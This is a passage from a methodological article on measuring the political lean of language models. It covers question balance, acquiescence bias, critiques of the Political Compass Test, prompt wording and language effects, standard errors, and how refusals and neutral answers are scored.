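The mix of topics needs the same care. Peng and colleagues use 19 items on divisive topics, and ten of them ask which party would do a better job on some issue. These ten would outweigh the items on abortion, immigration and the presidential race combined in a plain average, though they concern the parties' reputations more than policy. Two of the four abortion items differ only in whether they say "fetus" or "embryo", so one opinion may count twice.

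An uneven mix of topics matters because a model can lean left on some topics and right on others. Aldahoul and colleagues found that a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. The models' overall scores were moderate because these strong positions cancelled out. Adding items on one topic could shift such a model's overall score left or right. Averaging within each topic first prevents this, and publishing the topic scores lets readers see any cancellation.

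Questions of fact should stay out of the lean score, since a model can match one party just by being right. Peng and colleagues score their five factual items for accuracy instead. Each item offers two opposing statements, and the ones they mark as true don't all favour one party. These include the statements that Biden legitimately won the 2020 election and that investigators found classified documents in his garage.

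Another of the five questions, whether Trump's 2016 campaign "colluded" with Russia, is hard to classify as fact or value because the answer depends partly on what counts as collusion. A useful test is whether people with opposite political goals would have to accept the same answer once they had the evidence. By this test, "Do more border agents reduce illegal crossings?" is a question of fact, and "Should the government hire more border agents?" is a question of value.

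### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it asserts, a tendency called agreement bias or acquiescence. Pew Research Center reports that it is more common among less educated respondents and stronger when an interviewer is present. It can also distort answers to questions of fact. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* points out that researchers often ask whether people agree with a false claim, such as the rumour that Barack Obama was born abroad. A person who agrees out of habit is then counted as believing the claim.

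In a political questionnaire, the habit can create a lean out of nothing. Take ten statements, and count +1 for each right-leaning answer and −1 for each left-leaning one. A statement is right-coded if agreeing with it is the right-leaning answer, and left-coded if agreeing is the left-leaning one. The average scores are:

| Respondent | 7 right-coded, 3 left-coded | 5 right-coded, 5 left-coded |
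|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | +0.4 | 0 |
| Always disagrees | −0.4 | 0 |
| Always gives the left-leaning answer | −1 | −1 |

With the unbalanced set, a respondent who agrees with everything looks fairly right-wing. Balancing the set removes that false lean, while a consistent left-winger still scores as left-wing. Balancing doesn't stop respondents from agreeing automatically, so a left-winger who does this on some statements will score closer to zero than they should.

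The question format can also help. Pew recommends offering a choice between two statements instead of asking whether people agree with one. ANES has rewritten response options so that they name what is being asked about. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) set out to evaluate this change. For instance, a question asking whether legal immigration should be easier, harder or about the same contains no statement to agree with.

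Models may have the opposite tendency and favor "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts in several forms. In one form the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and in another it answered yes or no to a question such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent label, such as "void".

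Braun also asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "yes" means the clause is void. GPT-4o answered "yes" 1,918 times, but it chose "void" only 1,265 times when asked to pick between the labels "valid" and "void". The other four models changed in the same direction. These counts fit a tendency to disagree better than they fit Braun's conclusion that models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun reached that conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers, even though "no" here means "valid".

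*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which asked models to judge stories, also found a preference for "no". It appeared in every combination of model and language on plain yes/no questions, and reversing which answer meant "yes" shifted the results by 22 percentage points on average. Its strength varied between combinations, and its direction changed in 19 of 48 cases when the questions were negated. Neither study used political items, but they are still a good reason to balance a questionnaire, which protects the score against a preference for either answer, rather than to assume that models agree too readily and correct for that.

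### Flaws of the Political Compass Test

Törnberg and Schimmel describe the Political Compass Test as the most widely used instrument for auditing models' politics. Survey researchers would have basic objections to it. Pew tries out new questions in focus groups and interviews before using them, but Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (*Only a Little to the Left*, 2025) found little documentation of how the test's creators developed its statements or whom they tested them on. Someone who disagrees with the statement "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers" could be objecting to mothers having careers or to the idea that homemaking is their first duty.

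The quiz is also unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel classed 36 of its 62 statements as right-coded, 20 as left-coded and six as non-political. The economic statements are nearly even, at 11 to 10, but the social ones split 25 to 10. Törnberg and Schimmel score "agree" as 1 and "strongly agree" as 2, with the sign depending on the statement's direction. Choosing "agree" every time therefore gives

$$\frac{36-20}{62}\approx +0.26$$

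which is to the right of centre.

They argue that the imbalance makes their finding of a left lean more convincing, because a habit of agreeing would have pushed the models right. That argument fails if models tend to disagree. Choosing "strongly disagree" every time gives −0.52, further left than the −0.42 they measured for Llama 4 Maverick, so a habit of disagreeing could in principle account for that model's entire score. The other five models scored between −1.10 and −1.23, too far left to result from giving the same answer every time.

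The website does not publish its scoring, so Debevc and colleagues worked it out. They submitted 372 sets of random answers, fitted a model to 322 of the results and predicted the other 50 almost exactly. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic axis and 43 only the social axis. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. The economic score is noisier because it depends on fewer items with larger weights. Random answers give it a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for the social score.

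The one remaining statement, about preventing monopolies, affects neither score. All the others count, including "Astrology accurately explains many things" and five more that Törnberg and Schimmel consider non-political. A model that rejects astrology because the evidence is against it therefore changes its measured political position.

Random answers, averaged over many attempts, also score at the exact centre. Always picking the first option has the same result if the researcher rotates the options. Gemma 3 1B's central score did not reflect moderation and may have come about in one of these ways. Always choosing "agree" can instead move the model's score towards an edge of the compass.

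Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, question what the Compass's social axis measures. They gave 26 models the Compass and two other web quizzes, ten times each. One of the other quizzes, SapplyValues, scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. The Compass's social score correlated at −0.64 with progressivism but only 0.05 with authority. Models that scored as more libertarian on the Compass tended to be more culturally progressive but not noticeably more opposed to state power.

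The statements make this plausible. The social axis includes items on surveillance and one-party states, but also on sex outside marriage, religious schooling and whether abstract art is art. A person could hold conservative views on the last three and still want a weak state.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Almost all the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter, and a correlation is hard to detect among models that barely differ. If we count each model once, the result is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4. SapplyValues is also a web quiz, so a fault in its authority scale could produce the same mismatch. The two quizzes' economic scales correlated at 0.55, which is only moderate for scales with the same name.

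*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that further training changed models' Compass scores, but that political text did not change them differently from neutral text. Something other than the text's political content must have contributed to the changes.

Bernardelle and colleagues defend the Compass by citing earlier work in which models leaned in the same direction on many different political tests. Törnberg and Schimmel's results support this, since all six of their models also leaned left on the Typology and the ATP items. The ATP result is more valuable than the Typology result because it is based on real partisans' answers. A researcher can reasonably use the Compass to check the direction of a lean or to compare a new model with older results. Its flaws matter more when a researcher wants to measure the size of the lean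 or claim that a model is near the centre.

### An alternative from the World Values Survey

Faulborn and colleagues wanted better-established questions, so they took the items on political leaning from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades. They tested these alongside the Compass, 89 statements in total. Two members of the team labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on left or right and 0.76 on economic or cultural, where 1 would be perfect.

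They then had GPT-4 write a reversed version of every statement, so that a model that agreed with both versions would not appear to take a side. Their formula gives further protection by handling left-coded and right-coded statements separately:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{(A_R-D_R)-(A_L-D_L)}{2}$$

Here $A_R$ and $D_R$ are the shares of answers to right-coded statements that agree and disagree, and $A_L$ and $D_L$ are the same shares for left-coded statements. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, even if the set contains 36 right-coded statements and 20 left-coded ones, because $A_R - D_R$ and $A_L - D_L$ both equal 1.

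They tested eleven models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral and GPT families, using 30 versions of the prompt for each statement. No model was clearly on the right. The base models scored near zero, and instruction-tuned models were further left, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 showed a stronger left lean on the Compass than on the World Values Survey items, and the Compass exaggerated the cultural lean of one Llama model and both Mistral models. The models are old, but the comparison still shows that the choice of questions can change the result.

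The choice of questions also affected the ranking. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and the two sets of questions put 47 pairs in the same order on economics and 44 on culture. About one in six claims that one model leans further left than another would therefore have depended on the questionnaire.

Faulborn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two statements on welfare. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey's "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for", which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the conflict to framing, but many voters would accept both statements, and so would a model with a habit of agreeing. We therefore can't use the pair to judge which instrument is better.

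Saying that the Compass "exaggerates" assumes that the World Values Survey result is the right one. The survey's questions are better documented, but Faulborn and colleagues scored both sets of questions with their own labels and never compared the models with the survey's respondents. Their reversed statements have no human benchmark because nobody has put them to the public. One original statement praises a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament and elections, and its reversal calls for a democratic leader who works with parliament. Many conservatives would agree with the reversal, so agreement is weak evidence of a left lean.

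### Where the centre is

A zero on Faulborn and colleagues' scale means that a model sides equally with the left-coded and right-coded statements, but the average citizen need not score zero. If the right-coded statements are extreme, most people will reject them and appear to lean left. The Compass has the same problem, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that its origin matches the average view of any public. A researcher could check where the public falls on the original World Values Survey items by scoring the survey's respondents in the same way, but the Compass has no such respondents to score.

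Researchers who compare models with real people must still choose which people to use and how to average them. Barmettler found that all 66 models were to the left of the average member of the Swiss parliament. The largest party in that benchmark, the right-wing SVP, had 58 of the 184 members. If we number the six parties from 1 on the left to 6 on the right and give every member their party's number, the average member is at 3.8 and the average party is at 3.5. A model at 3.6 would be left of centre if we compared it with the average member, but right of centre if we compared it with the average party.

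In the United States, the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans, the position of the average adult, and the position of the average member of Congress may all differ. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that political neutrality is not well defined, so they describe where models stand relative to particular groups and avoid the term "bias".

A single left-right scale suits some countries better than others. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. In the United States, social and economic views had a correlation of 0.54, so people who are liberal on abortion and immigration also tend to favour redistribution. That was the highest correlation among the 96 countries where it could be tested, and the median was 0.01. In Hungary it was −0.16, so social liberals there were slightly more likely to be on the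 economic right.

A model that favours both abortion rights and redistribution resembles a typical Democrat, but in most countries that combination would not place it on either side. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most European countries divide most sharply over social issues and most Latin American countries over economics. Questions chosen because Democrats and Republicans answer them differently could therefore miss the issues that most divide people in another country.

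A claim about lean should therefore name the people the model is compared with and the period, as in "closer to Democratic-leaning than to Republican-leaning Americans surveyed between 2017 and 2021". This wording is clumsy, but readers can't check a claim like "left of centre" without knowing whose centre is meant.

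## Wording, answer format and repetition

A researcher can choose good items and still get a misleading score by asking each one only once, in a single wording. A model's reply to the border question depends on the question's meaning but also on the order of the options, the phrase that introduces them and random sampling. Pollsters see similar effects in people but can spread those effects over thousands of respondents. A researcher testing one model has to vary the wording deliberately to find out how much it matters.

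### A procedure for asking

These steps deal with the main sources of unwanted variation:

1. Fix the instruction in advance, for example "Choose the option closest to your view and reply with its letter only". Write about ten paraphrases of it, and use the same set for every item and every model.
2. Leave the survey item itself as the pollsters wrote it.
3. Vary the order of the options. Shuffle a list that has no natural order, such as the names of parties. Show a scale forwards in half the runs and backwards in the other half, which keeps the neutral option in the middle.
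4. Vary which letter or number goes with which option, since a model may favour "A" wherever it appears.
5. Start a new conversation for every question, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
6. Ask each item several times, with a different paraphrase each time.
7. Record the exact model version, the date, the temperature, any system prompt, every prompt and every raw reply.

Option order alone can produce a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated how a model would score on the Political Compass Test if it always picked the first option. If "strongly disagree" were always listed first, the model would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, regardless of how it would otherwise have answered.

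Researchers have often skipped these steps. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that gave the quiz to language models. Eight did not report settings such as temperature, and six of those probably asked each question only once with random sampling. Only three of the 12 tested anything beyond repeating the same prompt.

### Three ways to record an answer

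| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading option probabilities | End the prompt where the answer letter belongs and read the probability of each letter | Ignores what the model might have written instead of a letter |
| Forcing one option | Tell the model to choose, and record its choice | Hides how close the choice was |
| Classifying free text | Let the model write, then have a person or a program label the reply | Labelling errors and discarded replies |

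Reading a model's answer probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling a single answer. It also reveals near-ties, such as 45% for "A" and 40% for "B", which a single forced answer would hide. Debevc and colleagues scored these probabilities directly. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, also read them but kept only the most probable letter, which loses the information about near-ties.

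Developers of closed models often withhold the probabilities, so the method works mainly for open-weight models. Debevc and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the valid letters to add up to 100%, which can hide how rarely a model would answer with a letter at all. If a model would begin its reply with "As an AI" 95% of the time, the rescaled results reflect only the remaining 5%. Labat and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most probable letter sometimes differed from the answer a model gave when it wrote freely.

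Forcing a choice works with any model that accepts text and resembles what a poll respondent does, but it is hard to decide how insistent the instruction should be. Röttger and colleagues tried four, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the researcher would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80% of the time with each instruction, while GPT-4 hardly ever gave one. The Llama 2 models answered when the instructions were plain but stopped when the prompt mentioned harm. A study that uses one forcing phrase for all its models may therefore get complete data for some and almost none for others.

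Free-text answers are closest to what users read, but they need to be labelled. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled replies to label answers as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure when they kept only its most confident labels, but this discarded about a third of the replies. Hedged replies are presumably harder to label, so the remaining answers may make the models look more decided than they are.

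Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer and then pick the option that matched it. When the written answer ended with an explicit stance, the chosen option agreed with it 95% of the time, though only 75% of the time for Gemma 3 1B.

Multiple-choice and written answers can give different results. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B pick an option for each Political Compass statement and, separately, write pieces that took a clear stance on it. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it picked an option and mostly disagreed when it wrote. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement. The quiz contains statements from both political sides, so a change of political position would probably have produced some shifts from disagreement to agreement too. The pattern looks more like a general tendency to agree when picking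 an option or to disagree when writing.

Letting a model reason first can also change the result. Debevc and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the economic score was 0.33 points further left on average, and scores from different prompts clustered more tightly. The tighter cluster is not a better estimate of the same position, because the position had moved. The two modes also ran with different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

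Forcing the model to pick one option is the natural choice for a comparison with polls, because the respondents also had to pick from a list. Where probabilities are available, they can show which forced answers were near-ties. Free-text answers suit claims about what users read. A comparison should use the same method for every model.

### What a change of wording does

Röttger and colleagues also tested ten versions of the phrase that introduces each Compass statement. Mistral 7B scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on the statements and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" them, where the first number is the economic score and the second the social score. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) with "perceives" and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. Both shifts are about 3 points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own 2020 chart.

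Rewording the prompt also flipped individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", and disagreed when prompted for its "view". Its answers contradicted each other in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14.

The 3-point shifts are large partly because they compare the most extreme results from ten phrasings. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting the exact coordinates from one prompt, but much weaker evidence against trusting the direction of the lean. The models are also old, and Röttger and colleagues thought later ones might be more stable.

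Faulborn and colleagues tested each statement with 30 prompts, which combined ten openings with three versions of the statement: the original, a rewording and a reversal. They ran each prompt three times, which gave 88,110 replies in all. No opening moved an instruction-tuned model clearly to the right. GPT-3.5 varied the most of these models, while GPT-4 was almost exactly neutral when the prompt asked for its opinion. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 caused much larger shifts than the other openings, but in no consistent direction.

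However, not all 30 prompts are paraphrases. One opening asks the model to decide on the "truthfulness" of the statement rather than give an opinion, and the reversals deliberately change the meaning. Some of the changes in the model's answers may therefore be reasonable responses to a different question. Before counting a change as prompt sensitivity, a researcher should check that a person would give the same answer to both versions.

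### Splitting the variation into parts

To find out which features of a prompt matter most, Debevc and colleagues took the 300 prompt versions they had sampled for each of their eight models in each role. Each version combined one of 14 languages with an instruction, an optional introductory context and other features. They then split the variance of the score, which is its average squared distance from the mean:

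$$\operatorname{Var}(C)\approx\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid s)\big]}_{\text{answer randomness}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{design factors}}+\underbrace{\sigma_{\text{res}}^2}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Here $C$ is the score on one axis and $s$ is one combination of prompt features. Answer randomness is how much the score would vary if the researcher repeated the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. Each $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance due to one feature, such as language. The remainder is variation between prompts that no single feature explains, for instance because an instruction has an effect only in Slovenian.

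Language was one of the design factors with the largest effects, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. A shift of 0.8 would not change the sign of Gemma 3 12B's default economic score of −2.73, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models that are half a point apart. Storing the model at lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory, had the smallest effect on the larger models.

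The total is a sum of variances, so a language effect with a standard deviation of 0.8 contributes 0.64. The economic score had more answer randomness than the social score but a smaller remainder, so the two totals were similar.

A single sentence in the prompt can have a larger effect than the prompt's language. One of the introductory contexts told the model to accept each statement's premise without "applying a safety filter". This instruction moved the social score towards authoritarian by 0.59 to 3.12 points, depending on the model, when the models wrote an answer before choosing an option. Nearly all the features had statistically significant effects in the seven larger models. But with 5,400 prompts per model, even a tiny effect would be significant, so the size in points is more informative.

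For the larger models, Debevc and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero left the total variation roughly the same and turned answer randomness into prompt sensitivity. For example, suppose a model agrees with a statement 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. At temperature zero, it would always agree under the first wording and always disagree under the second. If agreement scores 1, disagreement scores 0 and each wording is used equally often, the total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but at temperature zero all of it comes from the change in wording.

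| Temperature | Variance within a wording | Variance between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At a temperature of zero, a model can always agree under one wording and always disagree under another, even if its probability of agreeing is close to 50% under both. Its answers then look perfectly repeatable, and the wording appears to have a large effect. Röttger and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of zero, so some of the contradictions they counted may have been near-ties. Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.

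Wording still matters in newer models. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. It placed each passage from a neutral prompt on a scale between the model's own arguments for and against. Most of the total variance (88%) was between passages that shared a model, language and topic but came from different prompts.

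That percentage reflects more than paraphrasing, because the prompts also differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they asked about. It stayed the same at a temperature of zero, which Amayuelas and colleagues take as evidence that it results from prompt wording rather than random sampling. The example above suggests treating this inference cautiously, since lowering the temperature can turn variation from random sampling into variation between prompts without changing the total.

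### Asking in another language

Translation changes every word of a question, and a score from an English test may not hold for people who use the model in French or Russian. Machine translation makes tests in other languages hard to interpret. Lerner and Yvon (2026) warn in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* that it can change the stance of a statement and may work less well on some parties' texts than on others.

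Labat and colleagues avoided this problem by taking questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already translated for real surveys. They asked their most consistent models 24 questions, each in 5,760 forms, covering every combination of eight languages, 120 option orders, three prompt endings and two kinds of answer label. They measured how many bits of information each feature gave about the answer. Zero bits means that the feature does not help predict the answer, and the maximum for five options is 2.32.

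In the seven most consistent models, language gave 0.19 to 0.35 bits of information and option order gave 0.21 to 0.26. The labels and the ending, such as an extra space, gave at most 0.03, so a researcher with a limited budget should vary option order before spacing. Order had more chances than language to look informative by accident, because there were 120 orders and only eight languages. After a correction for this, language mattered more than order in all seven models.

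The effect of language depended on the question. All seven models mostly disagreed, in all eight languages, that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. But answers differed by language on whether people need a job to develop their talents, and on whether adult children have the main duty to care for a seriously ill parent.

Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar pattern in written passages. Differences between languages that held across all topics accounted for 1% of the total variance, while differences that varied by topic accounted for 6.4%. A researcher therefore can't measure the lean in English and apply the same correction for French to every topic.

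These shifts don't necessarily mean that a model has absorbed each country's politics. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language usually moved all the political personas by a fraction of a point and kept their arrangement the same. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of each prompt, so they can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation's wording. An English test is enough for a claim about American users writing in English, but a broader claim needs human-translated items and a separate result for each language.

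### Why base models cannot be surveyed this way

A base model only continues text, so small changes in wording can make the prompt resemble a different kind of document, with different likely answers. A persona-free survey measures the default way of responding that an instruction-tuned model gets from later training, which a base model lacks.

Labat and colleagues measured consistency on ten of their questions by counting how often a model gave its most common answer across the 5,760 forms. A model that answered at random would score 20%. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.7% and the base version 27.6%. The base model's answers depended heavily on the order of the options, which gave 0.93 bits of information about them, compared with 0.20 for the instruction-tuned version. Averaging over all the orders would remove that effect but leave little consistent opinion to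 measure.

The political direction of the answers is just as unstable. Faulborn and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left with the prompt "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right with "Please respond to the provided statement". The near-zero average for base models therefore does not show that they are moderate.

Instruction tuning does not guarantee consistency. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 40.0% on Labat and colleagues' test, while the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B scored only 25.1%. It is therefore safer to check each model's consistency than to infer it from the type of training. The test is harsh, because most of its 120 orders scramble the scale in a way that no pollster would.

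Lerner and Yvon suggest another approach for base models, which is to measure the probability the model assigns to each party's speeches and manifestos. The models they tested predicted the texts of nationalist parties less well than those of social democrats. This method avoids having to ask the model for an answer. However, a model can predict a party's language well without tending to agree with the party, so the result can't replace a survey score.

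### What 90% stability means

Sakhawat and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict the evidence on wording. Across their 26 models and ten runs of each quiz, the identity of the model explained 90% to 96% of the variance in scores on the axes they listed. They concluded that political alignment is a stable characteristic of a model rather than random noise. Their statistic, eta-squared, is

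$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between models}}{\text{variation between models}+\text{variation between runs}}$$

Every run used the same standard prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so wording could not contribute to the variation between runs. Random sampling mattered little compared with the differences between these models, so ten runs of one prompt are enough to rank them on that prompt. Another prompt might give different scores. The prompt also told the models to put analysis ahead of refusing or hedging, which may have affected some models more than others.

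Suppose the variance between models is 9 and the variance between runs is 1. Eta-squared is then 9/10, or 90%. If the researcher uses a different wording for each run and this adds a variance of 4, eta-squared falls to 9/14, or 64%, although the models are the same. It would also fall if the researcher replaced the 26 models with a group whose scores were closer together.

Studies that vary other factors as well as the run can therefore attribute a much smaller share of the variation to the model. Amayuelas and colleagues attributed 12% of the systematic variation in their passages to the model and 62% to the language. But they measured each passage's position relative to arguments for and against written by the same model, which removes some of the differences between models. Their 12% and Sakhawat and colleagues' 90% measure different things, and neither is a general estimate of how much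 the choice of model matters.

### How many questions and how many repeats

Repeating a question many times can create false confidence. Suppose a researcher asks 19 items, the number of divisive items Peng and colleagues used, ten times each. The researcher scores a Democratic-coded answer +1, a Republican-coded answer −1 and a neutral answer 0, then averages all 190 scores.

If the items stand for political questions in general, the standard error of this average is roughly how far it would typically be from the result for an unlimited number of similar items:

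$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{nm}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $m$ the number of runs of each. The standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the model's average answer differs from item to item, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much its answers to the same item vary. With illustrative values of 0.7 and 0.5,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.49}{19}+\frac{0.25}{190}}\approx 0.16$$

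A researcher who treated the 190 answers as independent would instead get a standard error of $\sqrt{0.74/190}\approx 0.06$, which can change the conclusion. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. For a model that scores 0.20 towards the Democrats, a standard error of 0.06 gives a range of 0.08 to 0.32, which looks like a clear lean. The correct standard error gives −0.12 to 0.52, which is compatible with no lean.

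| Items | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 10 | 190 | 0.16 |
| 19 | 100 | 1,900 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.03 |

Adding runs barely reduces the error, because it only shrinks the second term, which is already small. Spreading about the same number of answers over 100 items instead of 19 halves the error. A researcher would need around 230 items with three runs each to get a margin of about 0.10 either side of the score.

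The formula assumes that the items are independent, so the true error is larger for a questionnaire with near-duplicates, such as Peng and colleagues' paired abortion items. Bootstrapping should therefore resample whole items, or whole topics, along with all their answers. Motoki and colleagues resampled the repeated answers to each Compass statement, so their margins of error cover the model's randomness but not the choice of statements.

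Wording is another source of error. If changing the instruction shifts the answers to all items together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a 500-item test that uses only one instruction has a standard error of about 0.11 instead of 0.03. Adding more items can't bring it below 0.10. Using ten paraphrases reduces it to about 0.05, and this requires no extra runs if each of the ten runs uses a different paraphrase.

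### When the items are fixed

Sometimes a study is only about the items it uses. A purchasing agency might prescribe a particular questionnaire, or a developer might want to know whether an update changed the answers to the same 19 items. Differences between items are then part of what the researcher is measuring, and the first term of the formula drops out. The standard error for 19 items and ten runs falls to $\sqrt{0.25/190}$, or about 0.04. The claim then has to be limited to those items, as in "the model leans towards Democrats on these 19 items".

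Comparing two models on the same items also takes less data than measuring the lean of either one, even if the items are a sample from a wider set. An item that draws a Democratic-coded answer from one model will often draw one from the other, and the researcher can remove this shared effect by subtracting the scores item by item. Suppose the true difference between the models has a standard deviation of 0.3 across items. With 19 items and ten runs, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.09, whereas treating the two scores as unrelated would give 0.23. A study may therefore show that one model leans further left than another without showing whether either leans left at all.

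## Refusals and neutral answers

The calculations so far assume that every request produces an answer, but a model may decline, write an essay that takes no side, or return nothing. The researcher has to decide how to count these cases, and the decision can halve or double a lean score.

### Four kinds of reply

| Reply to the border question | Example | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
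| Refusal | "I don't take positions on political issues." | The model declined, and its lean on this item is unknown |
| Neutral option | "Neither favor nor oppose" | A valid answer that sides with neither party |
| Balanced essay | Arguments for and against, with no option chosen | The model discussed the question but didn't answer it in the required form |
| Unreadable reply | A blank message, or two options at once | Nothing about the model's politics |

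*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish election study, counted refusals separately from neutral texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text on a five-step scale from wholly in favour to wholly against, with a separate label for refusals. GPT refused only 0.2% of all requests, one of the lowest rates among the models tested, but when the prompt did not ask for a side, it wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Counting neutral texts as refusals would have made GPT look like the most evasive model.

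They also got 1,952 blank replies. DeepSeek produced 1,720 of them, nearly always because it had reached the length limit, and its blanks outnumbered its refusals by more than two to one. The collection software had logged the blanks as successes, so the researchers found them only in a later audit. They recommend sending such requests again, which is sensible because a length limit has nothing to do with politics.

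A neutral option is a valid answer, but its meaning can be unclear. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff et al., 2025) cites research on human respondents in which middle options introduced ambiguity rather than neutrality. Someone who picks "Neither favor nor oppose" may have weighed both sides, may have no view, or may prefer not to reveal one. A middle option therefore doesn't replace a "prefer not to answer" option.

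Developers often want balanced essays. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) promises balanced responses on political topics. But an essay can cover both sides and still favour one. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) had 7,434 people rate AI responses on contentious issues. He counts a response as neutral if people with opposing views approve of it equally and as much as possible. By this standard, the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. A researcher who codes every balanced-looking essay as zero could miss this kind of lean.

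Automated graders can also rate evasive answers as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave this rating to a pair of responses when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Anthropic's main evaluation scores refusals separately from even-handedness, but separate scoring only helps if the grader detects polite non-answers.

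### How often models fail to answer

Peng and colleagues report an average response rate of 66% across their 43 models. Open-weight models averaged 76% and closed models 45%, a gap they tentatively attribute to stricter safeguards in commercial products. Two models gave too few valid answers for a lean score, and nine gave too few for an engagement profile. Judging by their regional counts, six of those nine came from China or the Middle East, three from the United States and none from Europe, so non-response also changed which countries' models they could compare.

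Their models came out between April 2023 and September 2024, and the newer ones answered more often. Later studies don't simply show that trend continuing. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models for a single letter. Barmettler gave them official texts of different lengths on Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asked seven open-weight models to analyse international political conflicts.

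| Study | Models | Task | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Six, in April 2026 | Survey and quiz items | 6.8% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Six, in summer 2026 | Essays, posts and similar texts in Swedish | 2.2%, including blanks |
| *Poli-Bias* | Seven open-weight models | Analysis of conflicts | 0% to 22%, full refusals only |
| Barmettler | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Referendums, short German text | 98% |
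| Barmettler | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Referendums, full text | 13% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing almost every question to refusing very few as the text it had to read got longer. With the short text in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, it refused 54%. Grok refused more with longer texts, going from under 9% of the French questions with the short text to between 50% and 73% with the two longer ones. Refusal rates therefore depend on the task as well as the model, so a rate from one study poorly predicts the rate in another.

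The 98% may also include replies that were not refusals, such as balanced essays, because Barmettler's program looked for a yes or no and counted any ambiguous or multi-paragraph reply as a refusal.

People skip far fewer questions than models do. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 questions on values from the European Social Survey, and the median respondent had answered all of them. Respondents most often skipped the question about their own place on the left–right scale, which 14.9% left unanswered. At least one model refused to answer that question at all, so the study dropped it from its main analysis. This kept the set of answers complete but removed the most direct question about political lean.

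### How far missing answers can move a score

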